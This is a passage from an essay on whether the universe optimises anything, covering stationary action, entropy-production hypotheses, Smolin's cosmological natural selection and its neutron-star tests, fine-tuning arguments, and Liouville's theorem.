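We can also derive the ball's path without mentioning where it lands. Divide the flight into short steps of duration ε and call the ball's successive heights x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. If we move only one of these points, xₖ, we change only the two steps next to it. The action is stationary under this change when

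m(xₖ₊₁ − 2xₖ + xₖ₋₁)/ε² = −V′(xₖ)

As the steps get shorter, the left side becomes mass times acceleration. The right side is the force, so this is Newton's second law. If the ball obeys this law at every moment, with no information about its future, its path has a stationary action. We include the landing point in the calculation because we want to find the path that connects it to the starting point. Glick makes the same observation about light. Both ends of the path are premises, and the second need not be special.

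If somebody bats the ball sideways on its way up, it lands somewhere other than the thrower's hand, and the principle holds just as well between the new end points. The hand was therefore not the ball's target by Flint's test of return after disturbance. Other systems that obey the principle exactly can also do badly on this test. A mass on a frictionless spring, if pushed, may swing more widely from then on. A ball in a valley does settle at the bottom, but only because of friction, which the standard principle leaves out because it covers only conservative forces.

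Some philosophers still think a teleological reading, one that explains what happens by an end, is defensible. Glick accepts that the end could be a property of the system's whole path, namely having stationary action, instead of the path's last point. He is open to this view but doesn't see in what sense a stationary history is the best one, especially when its action isn't a minimum. He prefers to treat the principle of stationary action as a constraint on what the laws of motion could be, like the conservation of energy. His main reason is that explanations based on the principle already work like explanations by a constraint, because they cite neither earlier causes nor a final state that the system aims at. He also points out that the principle carried over from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, which would be a puzzling coincidence if it were only a by-product of Newton's laws.

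The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that quantum theory has removed the need for any such reading. In Feynman's version, we calculate the probability that a particle arrives somewhere by adding up contributions from every possible path. Each contribution is like an arrow of the same length, whose direction depends on the path's action. Around a path of stationary action, neighbouring arrows point almost the same way and reinforce each other. Elsewhere they point in all directions and cancel. The arrows line up just as well around a saddle point as around a minimum, which explains why physics needs the action to be stationary but not least.

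Glick replies that the agreement between the two theories doesn't settle which one explains the other. He adds that the paths run through an abstract space of configurations, so their "interference" isn't an ordinary causal process like ripples meeting on a pond. Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, takes the possible paths more literally. He asks in what sense they are real and connects them with Leibniz's idea that possible things strive for existence.

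These replies make a reasonable case that the principle explains something, but they give much less support to the claim that the universe optimises. Energy conservation also constrains every history, and few people regard it as a goal. Finding a function for which the real history is extreme also adds little support, because one can construct such a function for any history.

### Entropy and energy flow

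Another limitation of the action is that it does not give time a direction. If we film a frictionless pendulum and play the film backwards, the reversed motion also has a stationary action. The growth of entropy does have a direction. Whether or not high entropy is itself a target, several researchers have looked for a more specific tendency in how systems use energy and produce entropy.

The second law of thermodynamics does not determine how fast entropy grows. According to the hypothesis of maximum entropy production, a system with a steady supply of energy settles into the state that produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow. Garth Paltridge used the idea in 1975 to model the Earth's climate. A heat flow F from the tropics, at temperature T₁, to the poles, at temperature T₂, produces entropy at the rate F(1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

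Suppose the tropics would be at 300 kelvin and the poles at 240 if no heat flowed between them, and that each unit of flow cools the tropics by one degree and warms the poles by one. Entropy production is zero with no flow, and zero again with 30 units, when both regions are at 270 kelvin. It peaks at about 15 units, with the tropics at 285 kelvin and the poles at 255. Paltridge's more detailed model reproduced the Earth's temperatures fairly well, and in 2001 Ralph Lorenz and colleagues reported similar results for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan.

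These successes don't explain why a climate should behave this way. Roderick Dewar tried to explain it in 2003 and 2005. He assigned probabilities to a system's microscopic histories by assuming as little as possible beyond the known constraints, and argued that maximum entropy production follows. In 2007 Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker identified an error that invalidates the derivation for systems far from equilibrium, where flows are no longer proportional to the differences that drive them. Many of the systems that people most want to explain, including living things, are far from equilibrium. Ilya Prigogine had also proved that certain systems close to equilibrium settle into the state with the lowest entropy production, so whether a system tends towards maximum or minimum entropy production depends on the conditions.

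Dewar later presented the principle as a method of inference instead of a physical law. On this view, if its prediction fails, we should conclude that we have left out a relevant constraint. This is a sensible way to use the principle, but it makes maximising a step in the scientist's reasoning rather than something the climate does.

Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation has a firmer basis. Suppose a system surrounded by a heat bath at temperature T releases heat Q as it changes from one state to another. Under standard assumptions, the detailed sequence of events is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A sequence that releases 10kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

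When light or regular shaking drives a collection of particles, those in an arrangement that absorbs energy well from this particular drive can get over barriers to new arrangements. Once the energy has escaped as heat, the particles are unlikely to reverse the change. Over a long time, the collection may come to look well suited to its source of energy, although nothing has reproduced or competed. England set out this argument in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). It holds only if other things are equal, because some arrangements have lower energy or are easier to reach, and these factors can outweigh dissipation.

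Later tests gave mixed support. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated random networks of chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of chemicals gave access to a strong source of energy. The networks tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of the driving force. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues studied small flapping robots confined in a ring. The robots spent most of their time in arrangements where the drive made them move least erratically, which isn't the same as absorbing the most energy. Driven matter can clearly organise itself, but the states it approaches depend on the system and the drive, so these results don't reveal one quantity that all matter increases.

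A bolder proposal starts from the number of futures open to a system. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer define a force

F = T_c ∇S_c

where S_c is the entropy of the paths the system could take over a fixed future period, ∇S_c points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system towards positions from which it has more possible futures.

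Suppose, for example, that a counter in a corridor of five squares must move one square left or right at each step. It has two possible two-step paths from an end square, three from the next square and four from the middle. If all paths are equally likely, the entropies are 1, 1.58 and 2 bits, so the force pushes the counter towards the middle. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the same kind of force made a cart keep a pole balanced upright, and made a disc use a smaller disc to release another that it could not reach itself. Both look like goal-directed behaviour, though nobody had given the cart or the disc a specific task.

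But Wissner-Gross and Freer had themselves added the force to the simulations. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in *The New Yorker* in 2013 that a real gas molecule doesn't tend to move toward the middle of its box. The same year, Hilbert Kappen argued that if time passes in discrete steps and random noise is equally strong everywhere, the entropy of future paths is the same at every position, so the force vanishes. The simulations are good evidence that keeping options open is a useful rule for a machine to follow, but not that the universe follows it.

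### Function and intelligence

In 2023, Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and their colleagues proposed, more modestly, that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to perform a function at least as well as a given configuration does. The functions selected for include lasting a long time, keeping a process going and generating novelty.

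Hazen, in *Robert Hazen on whether there’s a “missing law of nature”*, describes this as a second arrow of time, alongside the growth of entropy. Minerals are his main example. If only one in 10⁵⁰ arrangements of atoms forms a stable mineral, the stable ones have about 166 bits of functional information. The dust and gas that became the Earth contained little more than a dozen minerals, and the Earth now has nearly 6,000. The Moon, which has no water or plate tectonics, has only about a hundred known minerals, so the increase depends heavily on local conditions.

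The proposed law is less surprising than it first appears, because it assumes selection. If a process keeps configurations that perform well and discards the rest, performance should improve. The law doesn't explain why selection occurs in some places or how far it can go, which is the harder problem. Somebody also has to choose the function, as with the sand dunes. Hazen observes that a coffee cup is good at holding coffee, fairly good as a paperweight and useless as a screwdriver. If the cup falls and breaks, it loses almost all its functional information as a cup but gains some as a source of sharp edges. Someone free to choose the function afterwards could report an increase whatever happened.

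One could choose persistence as the function for everything. Persistent things accumulate, but partly because less persistent things have disappeared, and a rock that has survived for a billion years need not have steered towards survival. Hazen wonders whether selection for function amounts to something like purpose, but says he and his colleagues could be "spectacularly wrong".

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) gives intelligence the role that Hazen gives function. It defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. Fagan calculates this work by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had remained passive, so an avalanche that the agent merely watches does not count as the agent's work. A separate mathematical operation then keeps only the part of the agent's effect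 that serves its goal.

This definition of efficiency is a careful way to compare a brain and a computer at the same task, and physics does limit how efficiently either can process information. But physics doesn't determine the task. If one agent builds a wall and another knocks it down, each can score well on its own goal and badly on the other's. A claim that matter has an "arrow of intelligence", a general drift towards higher efficiency of this kind, would need two things in addition to this definition: a way to choose goals for matter that has no evident ones, and measurements showing that the efficiency rises.

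### From a tendency to a duty

Effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, draw a moral conclusion from thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and Bayeslord say that their movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture and use more free energy. They infer that people should help this process along, including by developing artificial intelligence, and they claim no particular loyalty to biological life. The results above don't establish such a bias for civilisations, but the inference would fail even if they did. As David Hume argued, we can't infer what ought to happen from facts about what happens alone. A forest fire releases stored energy much faster than the living trees would, but that gives nobody a reason to start one.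 Thomas Huxley answered a similar argument from evolution in 1893, when he wrote that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the cosmic process, not imitating it. An accelerationist can still argue that a large, energy-rich civilisation would be good because of the lives people could lead in it, but that argument would be just as strong if thermodynamics favoured the opposite outcome.

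## The view that the universe was selected or has a purpose

A bottle cap optimises nothing, but a designer chose its shape from many possible ones. The universe could likewise be an optimised object, even if its laws don't optimise anything. The most literal account is Leibniz's *Theodicy* (1710), in which God compares all possible worlds and creates the best one. Later accounts replace God with reproduction among universes, or with a purpose that belongs to the universe itself.

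### The best of all possible worlds

Leibniz held that God chooses among complete worlds, each including everything that ever happens in it. Not all possible things can exist together, so God can't assemble a world from the best parts of others. Near the end of the *Theodicy*, a goddess shows a priest a palace in which every room is a possible world. In some rooms Sextus, the son of the last king of Rome, lives quietly and does no harm. In the room at the top, which is the actual world, he commits a rape that leads the Romans to expel their kings and build a great empire. The palace is a pyramid with a top but no bottom, because there is a best possible world but no worst one.

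Leibniz gives more than one account of what God maximises. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), the most perfect world combines the simplest laws with the greatest richness of phenomena. Elsewhere he stresses the happiness of minds. An empty world might be simpler than ours and a chaotic one more varied, so God has to weigh simplicity against richness, but Leibniz gives no formula for doing so.

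An infinite set of options may also lack a best one, just as there is no largest number below 1. Leibniz replies that there must be a best world, because a world exists and God would have had no sufficient reason to create any world if none were best. That reply works only for someone who already accepts that a God who always acts for a reason created the world.

Suffering is the obvious evidence against Leibniz's theory, which Voltaire ridiculed in *Candide* (1759), four years after an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon. But Leibniz can always answer that a world without the earthquake would have been worse in some other way, and nobody can inspect other worlds to check. A proof that no world could be the best would count against the theory, though it is hard to see what observation could.

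### Universes that reproduce

The physicist Lee Smolin wanted an explanation that observations could refute. In *A perspective on the landscape problem*, Smolin (2012) keeps Leibniz's principle that everything has a sufficient reason, but does without a God who chooses. He agrees with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that we can explain why these laws hold rather than others only by supposing that they evolved.

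Smolin's proposal, cosmological natural selection, dates from 1992 and rests on two hypotheses. The first is that the collapse of matter inside each black hole turns into an expansion that creates a new universe, out of contact with the old one, whereas general relativity predicts that the matter collapses without limit. The second is that the constants of nature in the new universe, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces, differ slightly and at random from those of its parent.

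Universes whose constants lead to many black holes then have many descendants. After many generations, almost every universe should be near a peak, where nearly any small change to the constants would reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same. These peaks are the target, and Smolin (2008), in *The status of cosmological natural selection*, claims only that they are local. So a universe with very different constants might make far more black holes than ours without counting against the theory.

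In Smolin's theory, life is a by-product of selection for black holes. Most known black holes come from massive stars, which form in cold clouds of gas. Carbon monoxide helps these clouds lose heat, and carbon dust shields them from ultraviolet light, so Smolin argues that a universe good at making black holes will also have the chemistry that life needs. *Extending cosmological natural selection* points out that this is a separate hypothesis, since universes could evolve by natural selection even if the most fertile ones were lifeless. Winkler (2014), in *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, gives the example of a universe with much stronger gravity, whose matter would quickly collapse. Smolin can reply that the constants of such a universe are far from ours, but he still needs the link between black holes and carbon to hold for constants near ours.

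### Price's equation and the purpose of a universe

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner and the physicist Joseph Conlon put the theory into the mathematics that biologists use for natural selection. Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, start from an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let cᵢ be the value of some trait in universe i, such as the mass of a particle, and bᵢ the number of black holes it makes, each of which produces one daughter universe. The average trait then changes from one generation to the next by

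Δc̄ = cov(bᵢ/b̄, cᵢ) + E[(bᵢ/b̄)Δcᵢ]

Here c̄ and b̄ are averages over the generation, and Δcᵢ is the difference in the trait between universe i and the average of its daughters. The covariance is the effect of selection, and is positive if universes with high values of the trait tend to make more black holes. The other term, an average weighted by each universe's number of daughters, is the effect of imperfect inheritance.

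Suppose four universes have trait values of 1, 1, 2 and 2 and make 1, 1, 3 and 3 black holes. The average trait value is 1.5. The average number of black holes is 2, so the universes' outputs relative to that average are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each trait value by its relative output and averaging gives 1.75, and subtracting 1.5 leaves a covariance of 0.25. If daughters inherit the trait exactly, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Counting gives the same result, since two of the eight daughters have a trait value of 1 and six have a value of 2. If every daughter's value were instead 0.1 lower than its parent's, the average would rise only to 1.65.

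Gardner and Conlon describe purpose separately, as an optimisation problem:

max over t ∈ ℝᴺ of B(t)

where t lists a universe's N traits and B(t) is the number of black holes that a universe with those traits makes. This formula defines what would count as a better design, but doesn't imply that any universe has a good one.

They then prove six links between the equation and the problem, using two terms. Selection has "scope" if it can change the average of a trait in the present population, and "potential" if it would favour some new type of universe introduced by mutation. The first two links are that if every universe is optimal, there is no scope and no potential. The next two are that if all universes are equally far below the optimum, there is no scope but there is potential. The fifth is that if some universes do better than others, there is scope, and selection changes each trait's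 average by the trait's covariance with relative black-hole production. The sixth is that if there is neither scope nor potential, every universe must be optimal.

For example, suppose four universes make one black hole each, and the best possible type would make three. Selection can't change anything, because they all reproduce equally. If one mutates into the best type, it produces three of the next generation's six universes, and that type's share rises from a quarter to a half.

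These links justify saying that selection acts as if it were designing universes to make black holes, but they don't guarantee that it finds the best design. Gardner and Conlon's test for potential covers every possible type of universe, however different from the existing ones, whereas Smolin allows only small mutations. A population could therefore stay on a local peak indefinitely, even if a much better type were possible.

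Gardner and Conlon also say they are not claiming that this process drives the evolution of universes. Nobody has evidence that black holes produce universes, and some results in quantum gravity suggest that black holes simply form and evaporate. No known mechanism would alter the constants slightly. If they changed at all, one might expect much larger changes, such as the loss of electromagnetism as a long-range force. The meaning of "generation" is also unclear, because universes share no common time.

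If Smolin's hypotheses are true, the population of universes fits Flint's definition of an optimising system. If somebody reset the constants of most universes, later generations would move back towards a peak. But the peak is a target for the reproducing population, not for each universe in it. In a population of one, the covariance is always zero because there is no variation. A single universe with constants far from a peak has no tendency to move towards one.

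### Weighing neutron stars

When a massive star explodes, its core may survive as a neutron star, but a core that is too heavy collapses into a black hole. A lower maximum mass for neutron stars should therefore mean more black holes. Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown argued that particles called kaons collect in the cores of neutron stars and lower this maximum to about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. This happens only if the strange quark, one of the kaon's constituents, is light enough.

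The strange quark's mass could change considerably with little effect on chemistry or star formation. Smolin reasons that if our universe is at a peak in black hole production, the strange quark should be light enough for kaons to collect in the cores of neutron stars. A neutron star too heavy to have a kaon core would show that the strange quark is not that light, and that a lighter one would have produced more black holes. In *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, Rüdiger Vaas estimates that a heavy strange quark would make black holes at least ten times rarer.

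The predicted limit on neutron star mass has changed. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories*, Smolin (1997) wrote that a star of 2.5 solar masses would certainly refute the theory, and that anything above 1.5 would trouble those who trusted Bethe and Brown's figure. He later put the limit at 1.6. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, Brown, Lee and Rho (2008) agreed that a star of about two solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on the theory or refute it.

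In 2010 astronomers found a neutron star very close to that mass. Smolin's 2012 article then raised the limit to two solar masses, citing newer calculations for kaon cores that range up to that value. He accepted that a confirmed star of about 2.4 solar masses would contradict the theory. A forum post, *Did cosmological natural selection get a reprieve*, quotes him as saying in 2014 that the predictions he published in 1992 had survived. That claim is hard to accept for the original mass limit, since he had raised it.

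The heaviest candidates are now:

| Object | Mass (Suns) | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PSR J1614−2230 | 1.94 ± 0.01 | Radio timing |
| PSR J0740+6620 | 2.08 ± 0.07 | Radio timing |
| PSR J0952−0607 | 2.35 ± 0.11 | Companion's light and speed |
| Lighter object in GW190814 | 2.59 (+0.08, −0.09) | Gravitational waves |

The last object may not be a neutron star. *Bayesian inferences on covariant density functionals from multimessenger astrophysical data* (2025) describes objects in this range as either very heavy neutron stars or very light black holes. Radio timing is the most reliable method, because it measures how much the companion's gravity delays the pulsar's signals. According to *A NICER view of PSR J1614-2230* (2026), J0740+6620 is still the heaviest fast-spinning pulsar that radio timing has confirmed. Its estimated mass exceeds two solar masses by only slightly more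 than one standard error.

The case against the revised limit therefore depends mostly on J0952−0607. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, calculated its mass from the brightness and speed of a small companion star that the pulsar heats on one side. They left out six measurements of the companion's speed that fitted badly, which would have raised the mass to about 2.55 solar masses. Combining this pulsar with the other heavy ones, they put the maximum mass of a neutron star above 2.12 solar masses at three standard errors, but the bound is only 1.93 with radio timing alone.

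Estimates of pulsar masses can change. Astronomers once used a companion's light to estimate the mass of another pulsar, J0348+0432, at 2.01 solar masses, but radio timing has since reduced this to 1.81. So Smolin's limit of 1.6 solar masses is wrong, and his limit of two probably is too, though a better measurement could still change the second conclusion.

### Would more black holes refute the theory?

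Bramante and Raj (2024), in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, concede that Smolin's tests, taken at face value, may already have falsified the theory, but they doubt the tests are good. Lowering the maximum mass of neutron stars might add few black holes, because supernovae may rarely leave remnants between two and five solar masses. They also point to experiments on kestrels, in which adding eggs to nests and removing them both led to fewer grandchildren. A change that gives a universe more daughters might likewise leave it with fewer descendants in the long run.

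This would save the theory, but if an increase in black holes no longer counts against it, Smolin's main prediction loses most of its content. Bramante and Raj offer a different test. They suggest that heavy dark-matter particles could collect inside burnt-out stars and turn them into black holes over about 100 trillion years, roughly when the last ordinary stars go out. More than 75% of the ordinary matter in galaxies, instead of about 1%, would then end up in black holes. Detectors could find such particles, or rule out many of the masses and interaction strengths that this version needs.

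An older objection is that black holes can form without stars. Tony Rothman and George Ellis, quoted in the blog essay *Lee Smolin and his Failing Model of the Universe* (2017), pointed out that black holes from the first moments of the universe would produce daughter universes just as well. A universe with larger fluctuations in its early density would have more of these early black holes, and they would have nothing to do with stars or carbon.

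Smolin's reply relies on inflation, a burst of rapid expansion that many cosmologists think took place very early. (His theory probably needs inflation anyway, to explain why the universe started in such an improbable state.) In the simplest models, one number, λ, controls both the fluctuations and the amount of expansion. Raising λ makes the fluctuations larger but reduces the expansion, because space grows by a factor of about e^(1/√λ). If this factor was e⁶⁰, making λ four times as large would reduce it to e³⁰, and the region would end up about ten trillion times smaller across, a loss of space that outweighs the extra black holes from larger fluctuations.

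The reply fails if separate numbers control the fluctuations and the expansion, so Smolin predicts that a single number controls both. Bramante and Raj note that this is true of some currently favoured models, but in those models larger fluctuations come with more expansion, not less. Smolin's third prediction, that few massive stars formed before carbon was common, is also uncertain because the James Webb Space Telescope found unexpectedly bright early galaxies.

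Vilenkin, in *On cosmic natural selection*, raises a more theoretical objection. The universe's expansion is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is a constant energy of empty space, the cosmological constant Λ. In the far future, when almost nothing else remains, quantum fluctuations should very occasionally create a black hole of mass M, at a rate of about

Γ ~ e^(−M/T), where T = √(Λ/3)/2π

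in the natural units of quantum gravity. For our universe this is at most about e^(−10⁶¹), but an endless future would still contain infinitely many of these black holes, far more than stars will ever leave. Making Λ four times as large would double T and halve the exponent, which would increase the rate enormously. A slightly larger Λ would therefore be better for black holes, contrary to Smolin's prediction.

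Smolin replies that the argument extends known physics to times about 10⁶⁰ times the present age of the universe. The energy of empty space might fade before then, and most of the black holes would be so small that only an unknown theory of quantum gravity could describe them. He adds that, by the same reasoning, random fluctuations would eventually make more DNA than living things ever have, and that nobody thinks this refutes Darwin.

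These are good reasons not to treat Vilenkin's calculation as a refutation. But the same caution about untested physics also weakens Smolin's theory, which depends on unknown quantum gravity. It needs collapsing matter to bounce and the constants to change only slightly when it does.

In *Cosmic Natural Selection*, Leonard Susskind argues that black holes may not be the main way universes reproduce. In some models, inflation never stops everywhere and keeps producing new universes. If the fastest reproducers dominate, he says, we should expect the largest possible cosmological constant, but ours is tiny. Smolin answers that his predictions apply to universes descended through many generations of black holes, however many others exist. This reply is consistent, but he has to assume that our universe belongs to this group, which might be a minute share of the total.

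### Life as the adaptation

Smolin holds that selection favours black holes and that life is an accident. Michael Price, a psychologist (not the Price of the Price equation), argues the reverse in an article for The Conversation. He argues that improbable complexity is the mark of natural selection. We recognise an eye as an adaptation because it is too complex to have arisen by chance. Life is the most improbably complex thing we know of in the universe, so Price concludes that if universes evolve, life is more likely than black holes to be how they reproduce. In his account, intelligent beings would eventually learn to create universes with laws like their own.

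Price describes this complexity as low entropy, and life as the least entropic thing known. This can't be right in the usual physical sense, because a crystal close to absolute zero has far less entropy than a mouse of the same mass, and no one considers the crystal an adaptation. Functional complexity would be a better criterion, but complex things can also be by-products. The human ability to do calculus, for example, is complex but probably didn't evolve because it helped people have more children. To show that life is an adaptation, Price would need evidence that it helps universes reproduce.

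His version makes one loose prediction, that technological progress will probably continue into the very distant future. A proof that no technology could create a universe would refute it, but the extinction of humanity would not, since other intelligent life might succeed. Louis Crane and Edward Harrison had proposed related ideas earlier. Smolin (2014), in *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, calls another version of the idea elegant, but would rather wait until observers have thoroughly tested the simpler theory.

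Smolin has also explored a way for laws to improve without a population. In *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021), he and six colleagues, including Stephon Alexander and Jaron Lanier, suggest that the universe learns its own laws. They write a range of possible physical theories using matrices, which are tables of numbers, and match them with neural networks, so that a solution of the physical theory corresponds to a run of the network. They propose that if the network can be said to learn without a teacher, so can the physical system.

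The paper acknowledges that the match is not an equivalence. Nor does the match supply a target. The paper considers several, including one that rewards variety, so that each part of a network of relations has surroundings unlike those of any other part. Correspondence with a learning machine is also weak evidence of learning because, as Wolpert and Korbel showed, which computation a physical system performs depends on how we decode its states. The paper opens a line of research but offers no prediction comparable to the limit on neutron stars. To test the idea, physicists would first need to choose one learning rule and work out how laws that followed it should differ from laws that never changed.

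### Purpose without a population

Several philosophers think the universe could have a purpose without having competed with other universes. Their usual evidence is fine-tuning, the claim that life is possible only if some constants lie within narrow ranges. Gardner and Conlon give the example of the neutron, which is about 0.1% heavier than the proton. If the difference were reversed, protons would decay into neutrons, hydrogen would be unstable and there would be no chemistry as we know it. The physicist Victor Stenger disputed how narrow these ranges are.

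John Leslie gives the most abstract account. In *Value and Existence* (1979) and later books, he suggests that the universe exists because its existence is good, without anyone having to act on that reason. The target is whatever has the most value. Pointless suffering would count against the view, though Leslie can borrow Leibniz's reply that a better world was impossible. A more basic difficulty is that we know of cases where somebody acts because a thing would be good, but none where its goodness alone brings it about.

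Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who analysed goal-directed systems) relies less on fine-tuning. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that physics and natural selection do not adequately explain consciousness, reason and value, and suggests that there may be natural laws that favour progress towards them. For example, if two chemical changes were equally likely under ordinary physics but only one led towards living things, such a law would make that one more likely. This requires some randomness in the ordinary laws, since otherwise the extra law would have nothing to influence.

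This account comes closest of the philosophical ones to describing a universe that optimises in Flint's sense, because if something destroyed an early form of life, the bias would still push matter towards another. Chemists could find evidence against it by showing that life arises easily under ordinary laws, or by finding no such bias where it ought to appear. Physicists have found no such bias so far, but they have hardly looked for one in the chemistry from which life began.

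In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Philip Goff argues directly from fine-tuning. He proposes that some physical constants are as they are because this allows a universe that contains things of great value. This might be due to a designer of limited power, to laws like Nagel's, or to the universe itself, which he thinks may be conscious and may have set its own constants in its first moments. A deeper theory that fixed the constants without referring to value would count against his proposal, as would proof that life could exist across most of their possible range.

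His argument uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for how evidence should change our confidence. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against a cosmic purpose, and constants suitable for life have a one in ten chance if there is a purpose and one in a billion if there isn't. Observing that the constants are suitable for life then multiplies the odds of a purpose by 100 million, making them 100 to 1 in favour.

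The weak point is the figure of one in a billion, which requires a way to assign probabilities to the values a constant might have had. No one has observed a constant being set. If any positive value is possible and equal intervals count equally, every finite range has a probability of zero. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup pointed out in 2001 that a universe that tolerated enormous changes would then seem just as finely tuned as ours. We can avoid this by setting an upper limit, but the probability then depends on the limit we choose. The figure of one in ten is doubtful too, because "things of great value" is too vague for us to work out which constants to expect.

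### Observers and many universes

Another reply to fine-tuning is the weak anthropic principle, which holds that nobody could have observed a universe unsuitable for life. This reply doesn't require the universe to have a target. Leslie answers with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to ask why he survived. Gardner and Conlon make a similar point by comparing the principle to the naturalist Georges Cuvier's view that we see well-adapted animals because the others could not survive. Cuvier's view explains why we don't see badly adapted animals, but not how the good adaptations arose, which Darwin explained.

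The reply becomes much stronger if there are many universes with different constants. Some will then permit life by chance, and observers will find themselves in those. Goff argues that inferring many universes from the fact that ours permits life is like walking into a casino, seeing somebody roll a double six and concluding that people must have been rolling for a long time. That conclusion is a mistake because earlier rolls make no difference to the one observed.

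The man's conclusion would be reasonable, however, if a doorman fetched him only when a double six came up. A double six has a 94% chance of coming up at least once in 100 rolls, compared with 3% in a single roll. The dispute is about which case resembles ours. Goff starts from the fact that this particular universe permits life, which the existence of other universes doesn't make more likely. His opponents start from the fact that some universe contains observers, which is more likely if there are many universes. The second starting point seems to me to better describe how we came to have any evidence, but philosophers have not settled the matter.

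The idea that many universes exist would be easier to accept if it made successful predictions. In 1987 Steven Weinberg argued that if the cosmological constant varies between universes, observers should expect a value not far below the largest that still allows galaxies to form. In 1998 astronomers found evidence of a small positive value below that limit. Smolin objects that the prediction depends on varying only this constant. If the size of the early density fluctuations also varies, galaxies can form with a much larger cosmological constant, and the small value we observe becomes improbable.

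## The view that a closed universe cannot optimise

The second law of thermodynamics suggests a target for the universe that requires neither a designer nor a population of universes. The entropy of a closed system almost never falls, so the universe should reach a state of maximum entropy, called heat death, from almost any starting state. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers whether this makes the universe an optimising system. If you picked a configuration of all its matter and energy at random, you would almost certainly get a nearly uniform gas, because configurations with stars and galaxies are so rare. If the basin of attraction contains all configurations and the target contains those with maximum entropy, the target fills almost the whole basin. Flint therefore concludes that the universe doesn't qualify, or is at most "an extremely weak optimizing system".

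### How much of the space the target fills

Estimates of the universe's entropy make this argument more precise. Physicists usually give entropy as a multiple of Boltzmann's constant, k. An entropy of S times k means about e^S microstates fit the macrostate.

Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, put the present entropy of the observable universe at 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ k. Supermassive black holes hold nearly all of it. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so the one at the centre of our galaxy, at about four million solar masses, has roughly three times the entropy of all the photons in the observable universe.

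Other estimates are lower. *Cosmological Budget of Entropy from Merging Black Holes* (Chen, Jani and Kephart, 2026) lists published figures for supermassive black holes from 10¹⁰¹ to 10¹⁰⁴ k. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives two figures, 8.6 × 10¹⁰¹ k in its text and about 1.8 × 10¹⁰³ k in its summary table. However, *Biocosmology* (2022) suggests that Egan and Lineweaver's figure may be several times too low, because the black hole in the galaxy M87 seems too heavy for the mass range they assumed.

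These disagreements hardly matter here, because the maximum is so much larger. Egan and Lineweaver cite a limit of about 10¹²³ k from the holographic bound, which limits a region's entropy according to the area of its boundary. That limit is about three billion billion times even their high estimate of the universe's entropy.

Heat death scores almost 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If we rank states by entropy and count those within one per cent of the maximum as heat death, the states with less entropy make up only about e^(−10¹²¹) of the total. The score therefore differs from 0 only after about 4 × 10¹²⁰ decimal places.

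Flint's description of the end state needs correcting. In a box of ordinary gas, the uniform arrangement has the highest entropy. Over large distances, however, gravity pulls matter into clumps, which raises the total entropy. A uniform gas filling the universe would therefore be far from maximum entropy. This doesn't affect Flint's conclusion, because his argument requires only that maximum-entropy states outnumber all the others, whatever they look like.

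This view also requires a fixed maximum entropy. *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026) finds that the universe produces entropy far more slowly than it could, and repeats an older observation that the maximum available entropy has grown faster than the actual entropy. Expansion has therefore taken the universe further from equilibrium. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies several theoretical entropy limits to the matter in the present observable universe. Two, including the holographic bound, grow without end as space expands, but a third levels off at around 10¹²³ k. If the maximum did grow for ever, the universe might never reach heat death.

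### Why exact states cannot converge

Mechanics provides a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the size of any particular target. The exact state of a system of particles consists of every particle's position and momentum. Each state is a point in phase space, which has one dimension for each position and momentum coordinate. If we know only roughly how a system starts, its possible states form a cloud of points. Liouville's theorem says that as a closed system evolves under classical mechanics, the cloud may move and change shape but its volume stays the same.

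Suppose a one-kilogram ball rolls without friction along a straight track. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metre along the track, at a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second. Plotted by position and momentum, the cloud of possible states is a square with an area of 1. Ten seconds later the ball could be anywhere from 10 to 21 metres along, so we know much less about where it is. But at any given position, its possible speeds now differ by at most 0.1 metres per second. The square has become a long, thin parallelogram, and its area is still 1.

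*Liouville's theorem and the second law* gives a short proof. Take a tiny rectangle in phase space with sides dq in position and dp in momentum. Let H be the system's energy as a function of q and p. During a short time dt, the sides become

dq(1 + (∂²H/∂p∂q)dt) and dp(1 − (∂²H/∂p∂q)dt)

One side grows by the same proportion as the other shrinks, so the area doesn't change.

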